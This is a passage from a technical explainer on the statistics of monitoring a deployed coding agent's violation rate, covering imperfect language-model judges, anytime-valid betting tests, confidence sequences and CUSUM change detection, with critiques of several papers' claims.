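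Feng and colleagues say that the condition holds if and only if the judge helps, which is slightly too strong. Their proof calculates the human-only test's margin from the true rate, but the test itself uses the tolerated rate, which gives a larger margin. The condition therefore overstates how well the human-only test performs, and a judge that narrowly fails the condition may still be worth using. Judge A is far from the borderline.

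A safer agent is easier to certify with either kind of label, but the judge has to be better to be worth using. Reviewers find fewer violations in a safer agent, so their count becomes more precise, while Judge A raises as many false flags as before.

### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues ran the test on three public datasets. For Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech (tweets), they used two small language models as toxicity classifiers and tested whether the share of wrong classifications was below a limit. For SafeRLHF, they tested how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. The judges were language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each comparison used 1,000 random draws of the data.

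Every method kept wrong certificates to about 5%. The test beat human labels alone when the judge was good or the classifier was poor, as the condition predicts. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially with weak judges, but no method matched the oracle. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because their test lets an operator see why a judge is or isn't good enough. That is a fair reason to calculate the TPR and FPR, but the operator can still base the decision on the more powerful method.

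One simulation used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated rate of 25%, with the TPR fixed at 0.95 and the FPR raised in steps. The rate of wrong certificates stayed under 5% throughout, but by the time the FPR reached 0.50, the judge was no more useful than the human labels alone.

### How exact is the guarantee?

Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample Type-I error control" in their abstract, which means a limit on the chance of a wrong certificate that holds for samples of any size. Their theorem is weaker because it limits that chance to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow, without specifying the remainder's size for a given sample. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate when the calibration set is tiny or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

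Their examples show how a small calibration set can mislead. They used the same classifier and judge on four samples of 25 tweets, chosen to illustrate disagreements between tests. The judge's estimated FPR was 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. With the first sample, the classifier was wrongly certified even though it was wrong 41% of the time and the limit was 30%. The inflated FPR had raised the translated limit to 67%, far above the observed flag rate of 45%. In the second sample the judge made no mistakes, so FPR(1 − FPR) and TPR(1 − TPR) were both zero and the formula allowed for no uncertainty about the judge.

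When violations are rare, whether the actual error rate is above or below the nominal 5% depends on the test. With Judge A, the calibration set above and a true rate of exactly 0.5%, the chance of a wrong certificate is about 3%. If the operator reverses the formula to raise alarms, adding the margin instead of subtracting it, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%. A false alarm is most likely when the calibration set understates the FPR, and in that case the formula also gives too small a margin.

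When an agent rarely breaks its constraints, a random sample may also contain no violations to calibrate on. If violations occur in 0.1% of sessions, a sample of 1,100 has a one in three chance of containing none, which leaves the TPR undefined. The operator would then have to add staged violations or violations from older versions of the agent.

### A judge that misses more can measure better

Judge A is poorly suited to measuring a rate because it makes many false flags. Judge B has a TPR of only 0.60 but an FPR of 0.002. In 10,000 sessions with 100 violations, Judge B misses 40 violations and makes about 20 false flags, while Judge A misses ten and makes 198.

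Suppose the operator wants an alarm that tells 0.5% from 1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power, and knows the judge's error rates exactly. If *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the flag rates at 0.5% and 1%, the number of sessions needed is about

*n* = [1.645 √(*f*₀(1 − *f*₀)) + 1.282 √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁))]² / (*f*₁ − *f*₀)².

| Labeller | Flags per 10,000 at 0.5% | Flags per 10,000 at 1% | Sessions needed |
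|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Judge A | 244 | 288 | 11,300 |
| Judge B | 50 | 80 | 5,900 |

(The exact plan for perfect labels needs 2,480 sessions, slightly more than this approximation.)

When violations double, Judge A's flags rise by 44 and Judge B's by 30. Judge A's count of 244 typically varies by about 16 between batches, and Judge B's count of 50 by about seven. The rise is therefore 2.8 times the usual variation for Judge A and 4.2 times for Judge B. A judge that caught only a quarter of violations but made no false flags would still need fewer sessions than Judge A, about 9,500.

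Judge A is better for finding individual incidents. At a violation rate of 1%, it misses ten incidents in a week of 10,000 sessions, while Judge B misses 40. But reviewers would have to read 288 flags to confirm 90 violations with Judge A, compared with 80 flags to confirm 60 with Judge B. If the judge gives each session a score, the operator may not have to choose, because a low cut-off can select sessions for review and a high one can be used to estimate the rate.

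Judge B's TPR is an average over different kinds of violation, which is a weakness when it is used to measure the violation rate. If it never detects deletions made by a script, and those deletions account for the whole rise in violations, its flag rate won't change. The same could happen with Judge A, but at most 10% of current violations can be of kinds it never detects, compared with 40% for Judge B. The operator should therefore check what Judge B misses before relying on it.

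The session counts in the table also assume that the judge's error rates are known exactly. If the operator estimates them from 100 violating and 1,000 compliant sessions, power levels off at just under 30% for Judge A and about two thirds for Judge B, however many sessions the judges label. For 90% power to be possible, the calibration set would need roughly 8,700 compliant sessions for Judge A and 2,000 for Judge B. Reviewers could get the same power without any judge by reading 2,480 random sessions. Using Judge A this way makes sense only if one large calibration serves for many tests, and the judge's error rates may well change before those tests are finished.

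A low FPR is also harder to estimate from a small calibration set. Judge B would make no false flags in about 14% of samples of 1,000 compliant sessions. In those samples, the normal formula treats its FPR as exactly zero. With 10,000 judged sessions, the alarm threshold is then about 40 flags, although an agent at the tolerated rate would get about 50. This raises the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 15%. Using an exact upper bound on the FPR would prevent this but somewhat reduce power.

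### Requiring more than one flag

An operator without a Judge B might try to build one by combining several judges. Suppose each has Judge A's error rates and they make mistakes independently. Counting a session only when two judges both flag it then gives a TPR of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an FPR of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Counting it when at least two of three judges flag it gives a TPR of 0.972 and an FPR of about 0.0012.

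The next table compares independent false flags with the opposite extreme, in which all the judges wrongly flag the same compliant sessions. Misses are independent in both cases, and the session counts are for the same alarm as before.

| Rule | TPR | FPR, independent | Sessions needed | FPR, shared | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.90 | 2% | 11,300 | 2% | 11,300 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 3.96% | 16,800 | 2% | 9,500 |
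| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.04% | 3,100 | 2% | 13,700 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.12% | 2,900 | 2% | 9,900 |

If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of three mediocre judges is nearly as good as a perfect labeller. If the judges share their false flags, requiring two flags is worse than using one judge, because it misses more violations and removes no false flags. If they share their misses as well, they always agree, so voting changes nothing.

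Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each judge's false flags fall on sessions that every judge wrongly flags, and the other half are independent. The two-flag rule then has an FPR of about 1%, which is half of Judge A's instead of a fiftieth. It needs about 8,300 sessions, and a majority of three needs about 6,200. Adding more judges would not bring the FPR below 1%, because all of them would flag those same sessions.

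Feng and colleagues used a two-flag rule on Jigsaw. One prompt described unsafe comments and the other described safe ones, and a classification counted as wrong only if both prompts flagged it. They report that this combination had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than a single prompt. The lower FPR makes sense, but a two-flag rule misses any error that either prompt misses, so its TPR can't exceed that of either prompt alone. If the TPR did rise, the single prompts in the comparison must have differed from those in the combination, or produced different outputs when run again.

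An operator can measure a voting rule's TPR and FPR by running the whole rule on the calibration set and treating its verdict as a single labeller's, without knowing how far the errors overlap. However, an operator who tries several rules and keeps the best will tend to pick one that did well on those sessions by chance. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data or, if that is impossible, correcting for the number of candidates. The same advice applies to voting rules.

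### Noise as lost usefulness

An operator who doesn't correct for noisy labels can still certify a system safely in some cases, but the system may then hardly do anything. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They let a language model decline questions when it is unsure. Their method, conformal risk control, uses a calibration set of questions with known answers to set how sure the model must be to answer. It accepts as many questions as possible while keeping an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered questions within a limit, here 10%.

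To test the effect of bad labels, they took calibration questions marked right or wrong and flipped a random share of the marks. The model was Qwen3-4B and the questions came from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They repeated each test on 500 random splits of the data:

| Marks flipped | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Splits over the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
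| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The table seems to describe the ordinary method, which uses one threshold. Salem and colleagues present it as a test of their hierarchical method, which sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, but the first row matches their results for the ordinary method. The hierarchical method also answered only 47.8% of questions even with clean labels.

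The collapse at 10% follows from the flag-rate formula. Random flips act like a labeller with an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90%, so if the true error rate is *e*, the measured rate is 0.10 + 0.80*e*. Even a model that was always right would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, which uses up the whole error budget, so it can answer only when the calibration sample is favourable by chance. For a tolerated rate of 0.5%, an FPR of 0.5% would have the same effect, and Judge A's FPR is four times as high.

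An operator who knows the flip rate can probably avoid much of this loss. Using Feng and colleagues' method, the operator would convert the 10% budget into an 18% limit on the measured error rate. The model could then answer many more questions, but the operator would need more calibration data because flipped labels shrink the measured difference between good and bad answers.

Salem and colleagues' conclusion that label noise makes the system more cautious and not less safe holds for random flips, but not for every kind of labelling error. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For random flips this rate is 50%, so they make any lower rate look higher than it is. For Judge A it is about 17%.

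For Judge B, that point is almost exactly 0.5%, the tolerated rate. Its raw flag rate would be correct there by coincidence, but it would show a true rate of 1% as only 0.8%. If a labeller never flags a compliant session but misses half of all violations, the measured rate is always half the true rate. An operator who certified agents from its uncorrected labels could approve one that violates in almost 1% of sessions, exposing users to the extra violations.

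## Testing continuously without inflating false alarms

With perfect labels, the operator can examine 2,480 sessions and raise the alarm if there are 19 or more violations. This plan allows only one check, after the last session. Most operators would rather check every day and act as soon as the evidence is strong, but with an ordinary test, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

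The damage depends on whether the looks use separate data. If the operator tests each week's sessions separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in *t* weeks is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, a formula given in GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python library. If the operator instead reruns the test on all the data so far, successive results overlap and the chance grows more slowly. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated it in 1969 for a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data:

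| Number of looks | False alarm, separate batches | False alarm, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

With unlimited looks at the data, a false alarm is certain in both cases. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this to the 1940s. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

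Lowering the error allowance at each look so that the allowances add up to 5% restores the guarantee but requires more data than necessary. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried this on simulated yes-or-no labels in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The corrected intervals were wider than those from a method designed for continuous checking, because the correction does not account for the overlap between looks.

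### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. The operator chooses two violation rates, here 0.5% and 1%, and after each session divides the probability of its label at the higher rate by the probability at the lower rate. The result is 2 for a violation (0.01/0.005) and about 0.995 for a compliant session (0.99/0.995). The test multiplies these ratios across sessions, and taking logarithms turns the product into a running total called the log-likelihood ratio. Each violation adds 0.693 to the total, and each compliant session subtracts 0.00504.

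The operator stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries. If α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of missing a rate of 1%, Wald's approximate boundaries are

upper = ln[(1 − β)/α] and lower = ln[β/(1 − α)].

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the upper and lower boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. The operator raises the alarm on reaching the upper boundary and concludes that the rate is acceptable on reaching the lower one. After 1,000 sessions, for example, 12 or more violations would raise the alarm, three or fewer would clear the agent, and anything in between would mean reading more sessions.

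By Wald's approximations, the test needs about 1,220 sessions on average when the true rate is 1% and 1,290 when it is 0.5%, roughly half of the fixed plan's 2,480. The actual averages are slightly higher because the last label usually pushes the total past the boundary. The test takes longest when the true rate is about 0.7%, where it needs around 1,900 sessions on average and sometimes far more than 2,480.

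The test ends when it clears the agent, which is a drawback for a monitor. If the operator restarts it each time, every new test brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. An agent at exactly 0.5% would then set off a false alarm about once every 26,000 labelled sessions. The operator can avoid this by removing the lower boundary and letting the test run indefinitely. The upper boundary then has to rise slightly, from ln 18 to ln 20 (3.00).

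### An alarm as a winning bet

The one-boundary version is an example of a more general method. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the violation rate is within its limit. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each label arrives, chooses a stake λ (unrelated to the weight in prediction-powered inference). The label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant session, and it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

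1 + λ(label − limit).

The stake can be zero or any positive number below 1/limit, which is 200 for a limit of 0.5%. At exactly 200, one compliant session would leave the gambler with nothing, and no later violation could rebuild the wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

If the true violation rate is *v*, the expected value of the factor is 1 + λ(*v* − limit). This is at most 1 whenever *v* is within the limit, so no choice of stakes makes the gambler's wealth grow on average. In 1939 Jean Ville proved a stronger result, now called Ville's inequality:

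P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability *p*, those cases alone contribute at least 20*p* to the expected wealth, so *p* is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check after every session, raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

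The wealth is an e-process, which Ramdas and colleagues define as a non-negative running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, under every distribution the hypothesis allows. They also show that if both rates are known, the best bet is the likelihood ratio, which makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the stake is 1.005, which doubles the wealth after a violation and multiplies it by 0.995 after a compliant session, the same factors as in Wald's test.

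Ten labels with two violations, an unusually bad start even at a true rate of 1%, would give:

| Session | Label | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.970 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.960 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.950 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.940 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.931 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3.861 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.995 | 3.842 |

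The operator would continue, since 3.84 is well below 20. With this stake, an alarm requires at least five violations, and about 138 compliant sessions cancel the effect of one violation.

At a true rate of 1%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 = 0.00194 per session. It has to reach ln 20, so the alarm should come after about 3.00/0.00194 = 1,540 sessions on average, or slightly more because the wealth usually jumps past 20. Because this monitor allows checking at any time, it would have detected a 1% rate by session 2,480 only about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the fixed plan. However, it can keep running and will eventually detect the rate in the remaining cases.

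### Choosing the stake

The false-alarm guarantee does not require a good stake. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators to choose stakes for tests of robots, and they prove that the guarantee holds even if the simulators are useless, provided each stake depends only on earlier data. But a poor stake can delay the alarm or prevent it:

| Stake | Average sessions to alarm, true rate 1% | Average sessions to alarm, true rate 2% |
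|---|---|---|
| 1.005 (best for 1%) | 1,540 | 340 |
| 3.015 (best for 2%) | may never come | 230 |
| Half the money on each | at most about 1,900 | at most about 290 |

The larger stake loses money on average when the true rate is 1%. The smaller one does so at any rate below about 0.72%, so it can miss a rate of 0.7% indefinitely, even though that exceeds the tolerated rate. Splitting the money between the two stakes is a sensible hedge because the total is never less than half of what the better stake would have earned with all the money. At worst, the better stake has to reach 40 on its own.

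Averaging also helps an operator who tracks several constraints, because running a separate monitor for each would raise the overall chance of a false alarm. The average of ten such wealths is itself a valid wealth, even if the constraints are related, so raising an alarm only when the average reaches 20 keeps that chance within 5%. Detection can be slower if only one constraint has a problem, because its wealth may have to reach 200 by itself. At a 1% rate, that takes about 2,730 sessions, compared with 1,540 to reach 20.

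The guarantee holds only if the chance of a violation in the next session is within the limit, whatever happened in earlier sessions. If one user sends twenty nearly identical requests and the agent mishandles the first, it will probably mishandle the others, and the wealth could grow large even though the overall rate is acceptable. Drawing sessions at random from a large pool mostly prevents this.

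### Confidence sequences

A bet against a limit of 0.5% leads only to an alarm or no alarm, but the operator will also want to know which rates remain plausible. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain an interval by running a separate game against every candidate rate. At any moment, the interval contains the candidates whose games have not yet reached a wealth of 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05. The wealth in the game against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which provides the uniform soundness described earlier for fairness monitors.

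The calculation is simple if the gambler in each game spreads the money evenly over all possible true rates from 0% to 100%. After *n* sessions with *d* violations, the interval then excludes a candidate rate when

P(exactly *d* violations in *n* sessions, at that rate) ≤ α/(*n* + 1).

Suppose reviewers find 20 violations in 2,000 sessions. The confidence sequence runs from 0.35% to 2.2%, while an ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.65% to 1.54%. The confidence sequence is wider partly because it allows unlimited looks, and partly because it places some bets on implausible rates such as 50%. If the operator decides in advance to bet only on rates up to 5%, the interval narrows to between 0.44% and 1.9%. It still includes the tolerated rate, so the operator cannot yet raise an alarm. An operator who used the ordinary interval, as if this were the only look, would raise one because that whole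 interval lies above the tolerated rate.

### Betting on noisy labels

With an imperfect judge, the gambler bets on flags, so the limit has to be the flag rate that the tolerated violation rate implies. For Judge A this is 2.44%, as in the certifying test, and each session multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(flag − 0.0244),

where flag is 1 or 0. The best stake for detecting a violation rate of 1%, and the average time to an alarm at that rate, are:

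| Labeller | Flag rate at 0.5% | Flag rate at 1% | Stake | Factor for a flag | Sessions to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50% | 1.00% | 1.005 | 2.00 | 1,540 |
| Judge A | 2.44% | 2.88% | 0.185 | 1.18 | 7,790 |
| Judge B | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.602 | 1.60 | 3,940 |

A flag from Judge A raises the wealth by only 18%, because most of its flags are false whichever rate is true. Judge B needs about half as many sessions as Judge A, as it did in the fixed-sample test.

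These numbers are correct only if the operator knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the assumed FPR is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the agent is exactly at its tolerated rate but Judge A's FPR is 2.44% instead of 2%, violations appear to have doubled. A false alarm is then certain, after about 7,790 sessions on average. Even an FPR of 2.1% would raise the chance of ever getting a false alarm from 5% to about 20%. A monitor that adjusts its stakes to the data is more vulnerable to this error. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that their adaptive test will eventually raise an alarm if the average label stays above the limit, even if the judge's errors are the only cause.

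Podkopaev and Ramdas handle a similar uncertainty by splitting the error allowance equally between an upper bound on a reference error rate, measured once, and the continuous test. Judge A's operator could bound the FPR in the same way and raise the alarm at a wealth of 40. But with 20 flags among 1,000 compliant calibration sessions, the bound is about 3.1%, which raises the limit on the flag rate to 3.5%. Violations would have to exceed about 1.7% of sessions before the gambler could expect to win anything, so the monitor would miss a violation rate of 1%. With 20,000 compliant calibration sessions, the monitor would need about 35,000 monitored sessions to detect a 1% rate, even if the TPR were known.

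This protects against a small calibration set, but not against a change in the judge's errors after calibration. If there are enough reviewers, the operator could instead estimate the rate in each batch by combining fresh human labels with the judge's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

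### The average rate or the current rate

An agent's violation rate can change while the monitor is running, so the operator has to decide which rate the limit applies to. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average since the start. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled reference data and take an upper bound.
2. After each new label or batch, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
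3. Raise the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The operator can replace the reference rate with a fixed limit such as 0.5%. The aim is to ignore harmless changes in the data. In one experiment, a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifted images consistently caused alarms, although people would probably find those the easiest of the distorted images to read.

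The simple bet above does not work for an average. A rate that rises above the limit for a while and then falls back can make the gambler rich even if the average never exceeds the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a different confidence sequence, which allows the rate to change.

An average over all sessions reacts slowly to a change in the violation rate. Suppose an agent breaks its constraint in 0.3% of sessions for 50,000 sessions, and then an update raises the rate to 1%. The average takes another 20,000 sessions, with about 200 violations, to reach 0.5%. Until then, a monitor that checks the average against a 0.5% limit has nothing to detect. GLIDE warns about this delay and suggests averaging only over recent batches.

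Timans and colleagues instead test whether the current rate is within the limit at every step. In the example, the agent breaks this condition when the update arrives, so an alarm would be correct from then on. Their monitor, which uses the factor 1 + λ(label − limit), can also be slow after a long quiet period. With a fixed stake of 1.005, the gambler would lose so much during the 50,000 good sessions that an alarm would take about 77,000 more sessions at a 1% rate. The average rate would cross the limit far sooner.

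They reduce this problem by changing the stake as labels arrive. If *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of past labels, the stake is

λ = (*m* − limit)/[*s*² + (*m* − limit)²],

but never below zero or above half of 1/limit. When past labels average less than the limit, the stake is zero and the gambler loses nothing. This formula is an approximation, and it is too cautious for rare violations. If *m* is exactly 1%, it gives a stake of 0.50, about half the best one, and the average time to an alarm rises from 1,540 to about 1,910 sessions.

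If *m* covers the whole history, the gambler won't start betting until the overall average passes the limit, so the 20,000-session wait returns. Timans and colleagues therefore also use sliding windows, which count only recent labels. The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the stake, because the stake still depends only on past labels, but it fails if the operator also erases old losses from the wealth, because each erasure gives the gambler another chance to reach 20. Change-detection statistics allow such restarts, but they limit how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever does.

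Timans and colleagues tested the method on image classification, satellite images and data from naval turbines, with limits of 10%. It raised alarms sooner than the other methods that controlled false alarms. Comparing the raw running average with the limit led to false alarms, but this result doesn't apply to Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which puts a confidence bound around the average. The window lengths are a poor guide for an agent that rarely breaks its constraint, because at a violation rate of 1%, a window of 50 sessions usually contains no violations and one of 365 contains about four. The coding agent's operator would probably need a window of several thousand sessions.

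The current rate is the better target for catching a harmful update. The average makes more sense when the limit is on total damage over a period, such as the number of deleted branches the operator can restore in a year.

### Sampling until a limit is certified or refuted

The operator can also bet in the opposite direction, to show that the rate is below the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the factor 1 + κ(target − loss), where κ is the stake, for tasks such as extracting names from text. With a target of 0.5% and the largest possible stake, the operator could certify an agent after 598 clean sessions, the same number as in the ordinary calculation for a clean sample, but a single violation would reduce the wealth to zero. A stake of 0.80 requires about 750 clean sessions, and a violation cuts the wealth to a fifth. Kotte limits the stake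 to 0.5, which is reasonable for targets of 5% or more but would require 1,200 clean sessions for a target of 0.5%.

This kind of certificate holds in the future only if the rate stays the same. Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that kept checking the new data certified none of the 16.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tests for both outcomes at once. The procedure applies to a single prompt, because some prompts lead to false answers much more often than others. It samples one answer at a time, an automatic checker marks each answer as valid or invalid, and after *n* answers the interval for the failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus

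*r* = √[ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ)/(2*n*)],

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Sampling stops with the verdict "feasible" if the whole interval is within the limit and "infeasible" if it is all above. If neither happens within a maximum number of samples, the prompt is "undecided". The system answers the user only after a "feasible" verdict.

The coding agent's operator could use the procedure to investigate one risky request, for instance by replaying "clean up old branches" in a test environment until it was clear whether the agent deleted shared branches more often than some limit. The result would describe only that request, not the overall violation rate.

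Mohandas tested the procedure on questions for Llama 3.3 70B, with a limit of 40%, δ = 5% and at most 40 samples:

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

Some of these averages are impossible under the published formula. Even if every answer is valid, *r* does not fall to 0.40 until the 17th sample, so easy questions could not have received "feasible" verdicts after 9.3 samples on average. Even if every answer is invalid, an "infeasible" verdict cannot come before the seventh sample, but the average given is 6.1. Either the experiment used a different rule or the counts are wrong. The formula also seems slightly too narrow for unlimited sampling, because its error allowances at 1, 2, 4 and 8 samples are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4, and the sum of such a series grows without limit.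 This probably matters little with a maximum of 40 samples.

A bigger problem for rare violations is that the interval doesn't account for their low variance. Certifying a rate below 0.5% would take about 132,000 clean samples with the interval and about 750 with the bet. Mohandas defends the wide interval as safer when the checker is unreliable, but this is unconvincing because both methods are valid for any labels between 0 and 1 and certify only the rate at which the checker marks answers as invalid.

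## Detecting a rise with few human labels

Suppose reviewers can read 500 randomly chosen sessions a week, 5% of the coding agent's 10,000, and label them all correctly. The agent has stayed at its tolerated rate of 0.5% for months when an update doubles the rate to 1%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the prompts, the tools and the refusal policy among the possible sources of such a change.

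A bet with a fixed stake would react slowly after so many good months. Using a rolling window would drop the old sessions, but an ordinary test repeated on every new window raises many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a test of this kind, used to monitor a judge for changes, raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. Change-detection methods also discard old evidence, but they let the operator calculate how often false alarms will occur.

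### Evidence that restarts

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps the same running total of scores as Wald's test, but the total can't fall below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + score of session *n*).

The operator raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Months of good behaviour no longer delay the alarm, because they can't push *W* below zero. Each violation adds 0.693, so a threshold of 3.6 requires at least six violations fairly close together. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that *W* also equals the evidence for a change at whichever starting point makes that evidence strongest, so the operator doesn't have to guess when the change happened.

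The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which dates from the 1960s, adds up the evidence for all possible starting points instead of taking the largest:

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × factor for session *n*,

where the factors are the same as in the earlier bet. The difference is that the gambler now receives one new unit of money before each session and adds it to the bet.

Restarting makes detection much faster after a quiet period. In the earlier example with 50,000 good sessions before the update, the fixed-stake bet needed about 77,000 more sessions to raise the alarm. A CUSUM with a threshold of 3.6 needs at most about 1,480 on average.

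### The average time to a false alarm

A monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so nobody can keep the chance of one below 5% forever. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that if the time of the change is unknown but not random, the probability of an alarm before the change is not well defined. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of sessions before an alarm if no change ever happens.

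For an agent at exactly 0.5%, a CUSUM with a threshold of 3.6 has an average run length of about 27,000 labelled sessions, or roughly a year at 500 a week. The time to an alarm varies a lot, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is about 60%. That is probably acceptable if an alarm leads to a day of investigation. If an alarm automatically shuts down the service, the operator may prefer to limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5% and accept slower detection.

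The threshold of 3.6 comes from a calculation that assumes independent sessions. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that a CUSUM threshold equal to the logarithm of the required average run length is always high enough, a result that *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) restates. For 27,000 sessions that threshold is 10.2, which is higher than necessary when violations are rare and would raise the average delay at a 1% rate from 1,480 labelled sessions to about 4,900. The corresponding rule for Shiryaev-Roberts is much tighter, since a threshold of 27,000 gives an average run length of at least 27,000 and at most about 54,000. The upper limit holds because one violation can at most double the total. *E-detectors* (2022) extends both statistics to data that may not be independent and keeps the guarantee on the average run length.

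A monitor can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. One that raises the alarm on its first day half the time could still have an average run length of a year, as long as it stayed silent for about two years otherwise. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that this can't happen with e-detectors, the family of statistics from the 2022 paper. With a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* sessions is at most *t*/*b*. With a threshold of 27,000, the chance of a false alarm among the first week's 500 labels is at most 1.9%. Ramdas also shows that the operator can count labelled sessions instead of elapsed ones, so the reviewers' pace doesn't affect the limit.

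### Measuring the delay

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no detection rule has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore measured a rule by its average delay when the change comes at the worst time and after the worst possible history. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure that still assumes the worst time but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred.

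The CUSUM takes longest on average to detect a rise when its total is at zero as the rise begins. It then needs about 1,480 labelled sessions on average, or three weeks of labelling, to raise the alarm. In that time, the agent handles about 29,500 sessions and commits about 295 violations, twice as many as it would have at the tolerated rate.

The operator can't do much better with the same labels. According to Xie and colleagues, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length. They also give a simple approximation for the delay when false alarms are very rare:

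delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *h*,

where *h* is the average evidence per session after the change. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, *h* is 0.00194, so the formula gives about 5,250 labelled sessions. That is more than three times the actual delay, which means that one false alarm a year is too frequent for the approximation to work here. It does show correctly that false alarms are cheap to reduce. Halving their frequency, to one every two years, would add only about 360 labelled sessions to the delay.

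### Adding the judge's labels

Reviewers read only 5% of sessions, but the judge can label the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines the two kinds of label in a method called PPRM. It uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, which compares a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began with an upper bound on the normal rate. The lower bound comes from three steps, repeated in every round:

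1. Have people label a few units and the judge label both those and many more.
2. Estimate the round's error rate with the tuned prediction-powered estimator, taking the weight on the judge's labels from earlier rounds only.
3. Average the estimates from all rounds so far and subtract a margin that makes the bound anytime-valid.

A single round can give a strange estimate. Suppose the judge marks 3 of 15 answers as wrong, and also marks the one human-labelled answer as wrong when the reviewer marked it right. With a weight of 1, the round's estimate is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Only the average over many rounds is informative.

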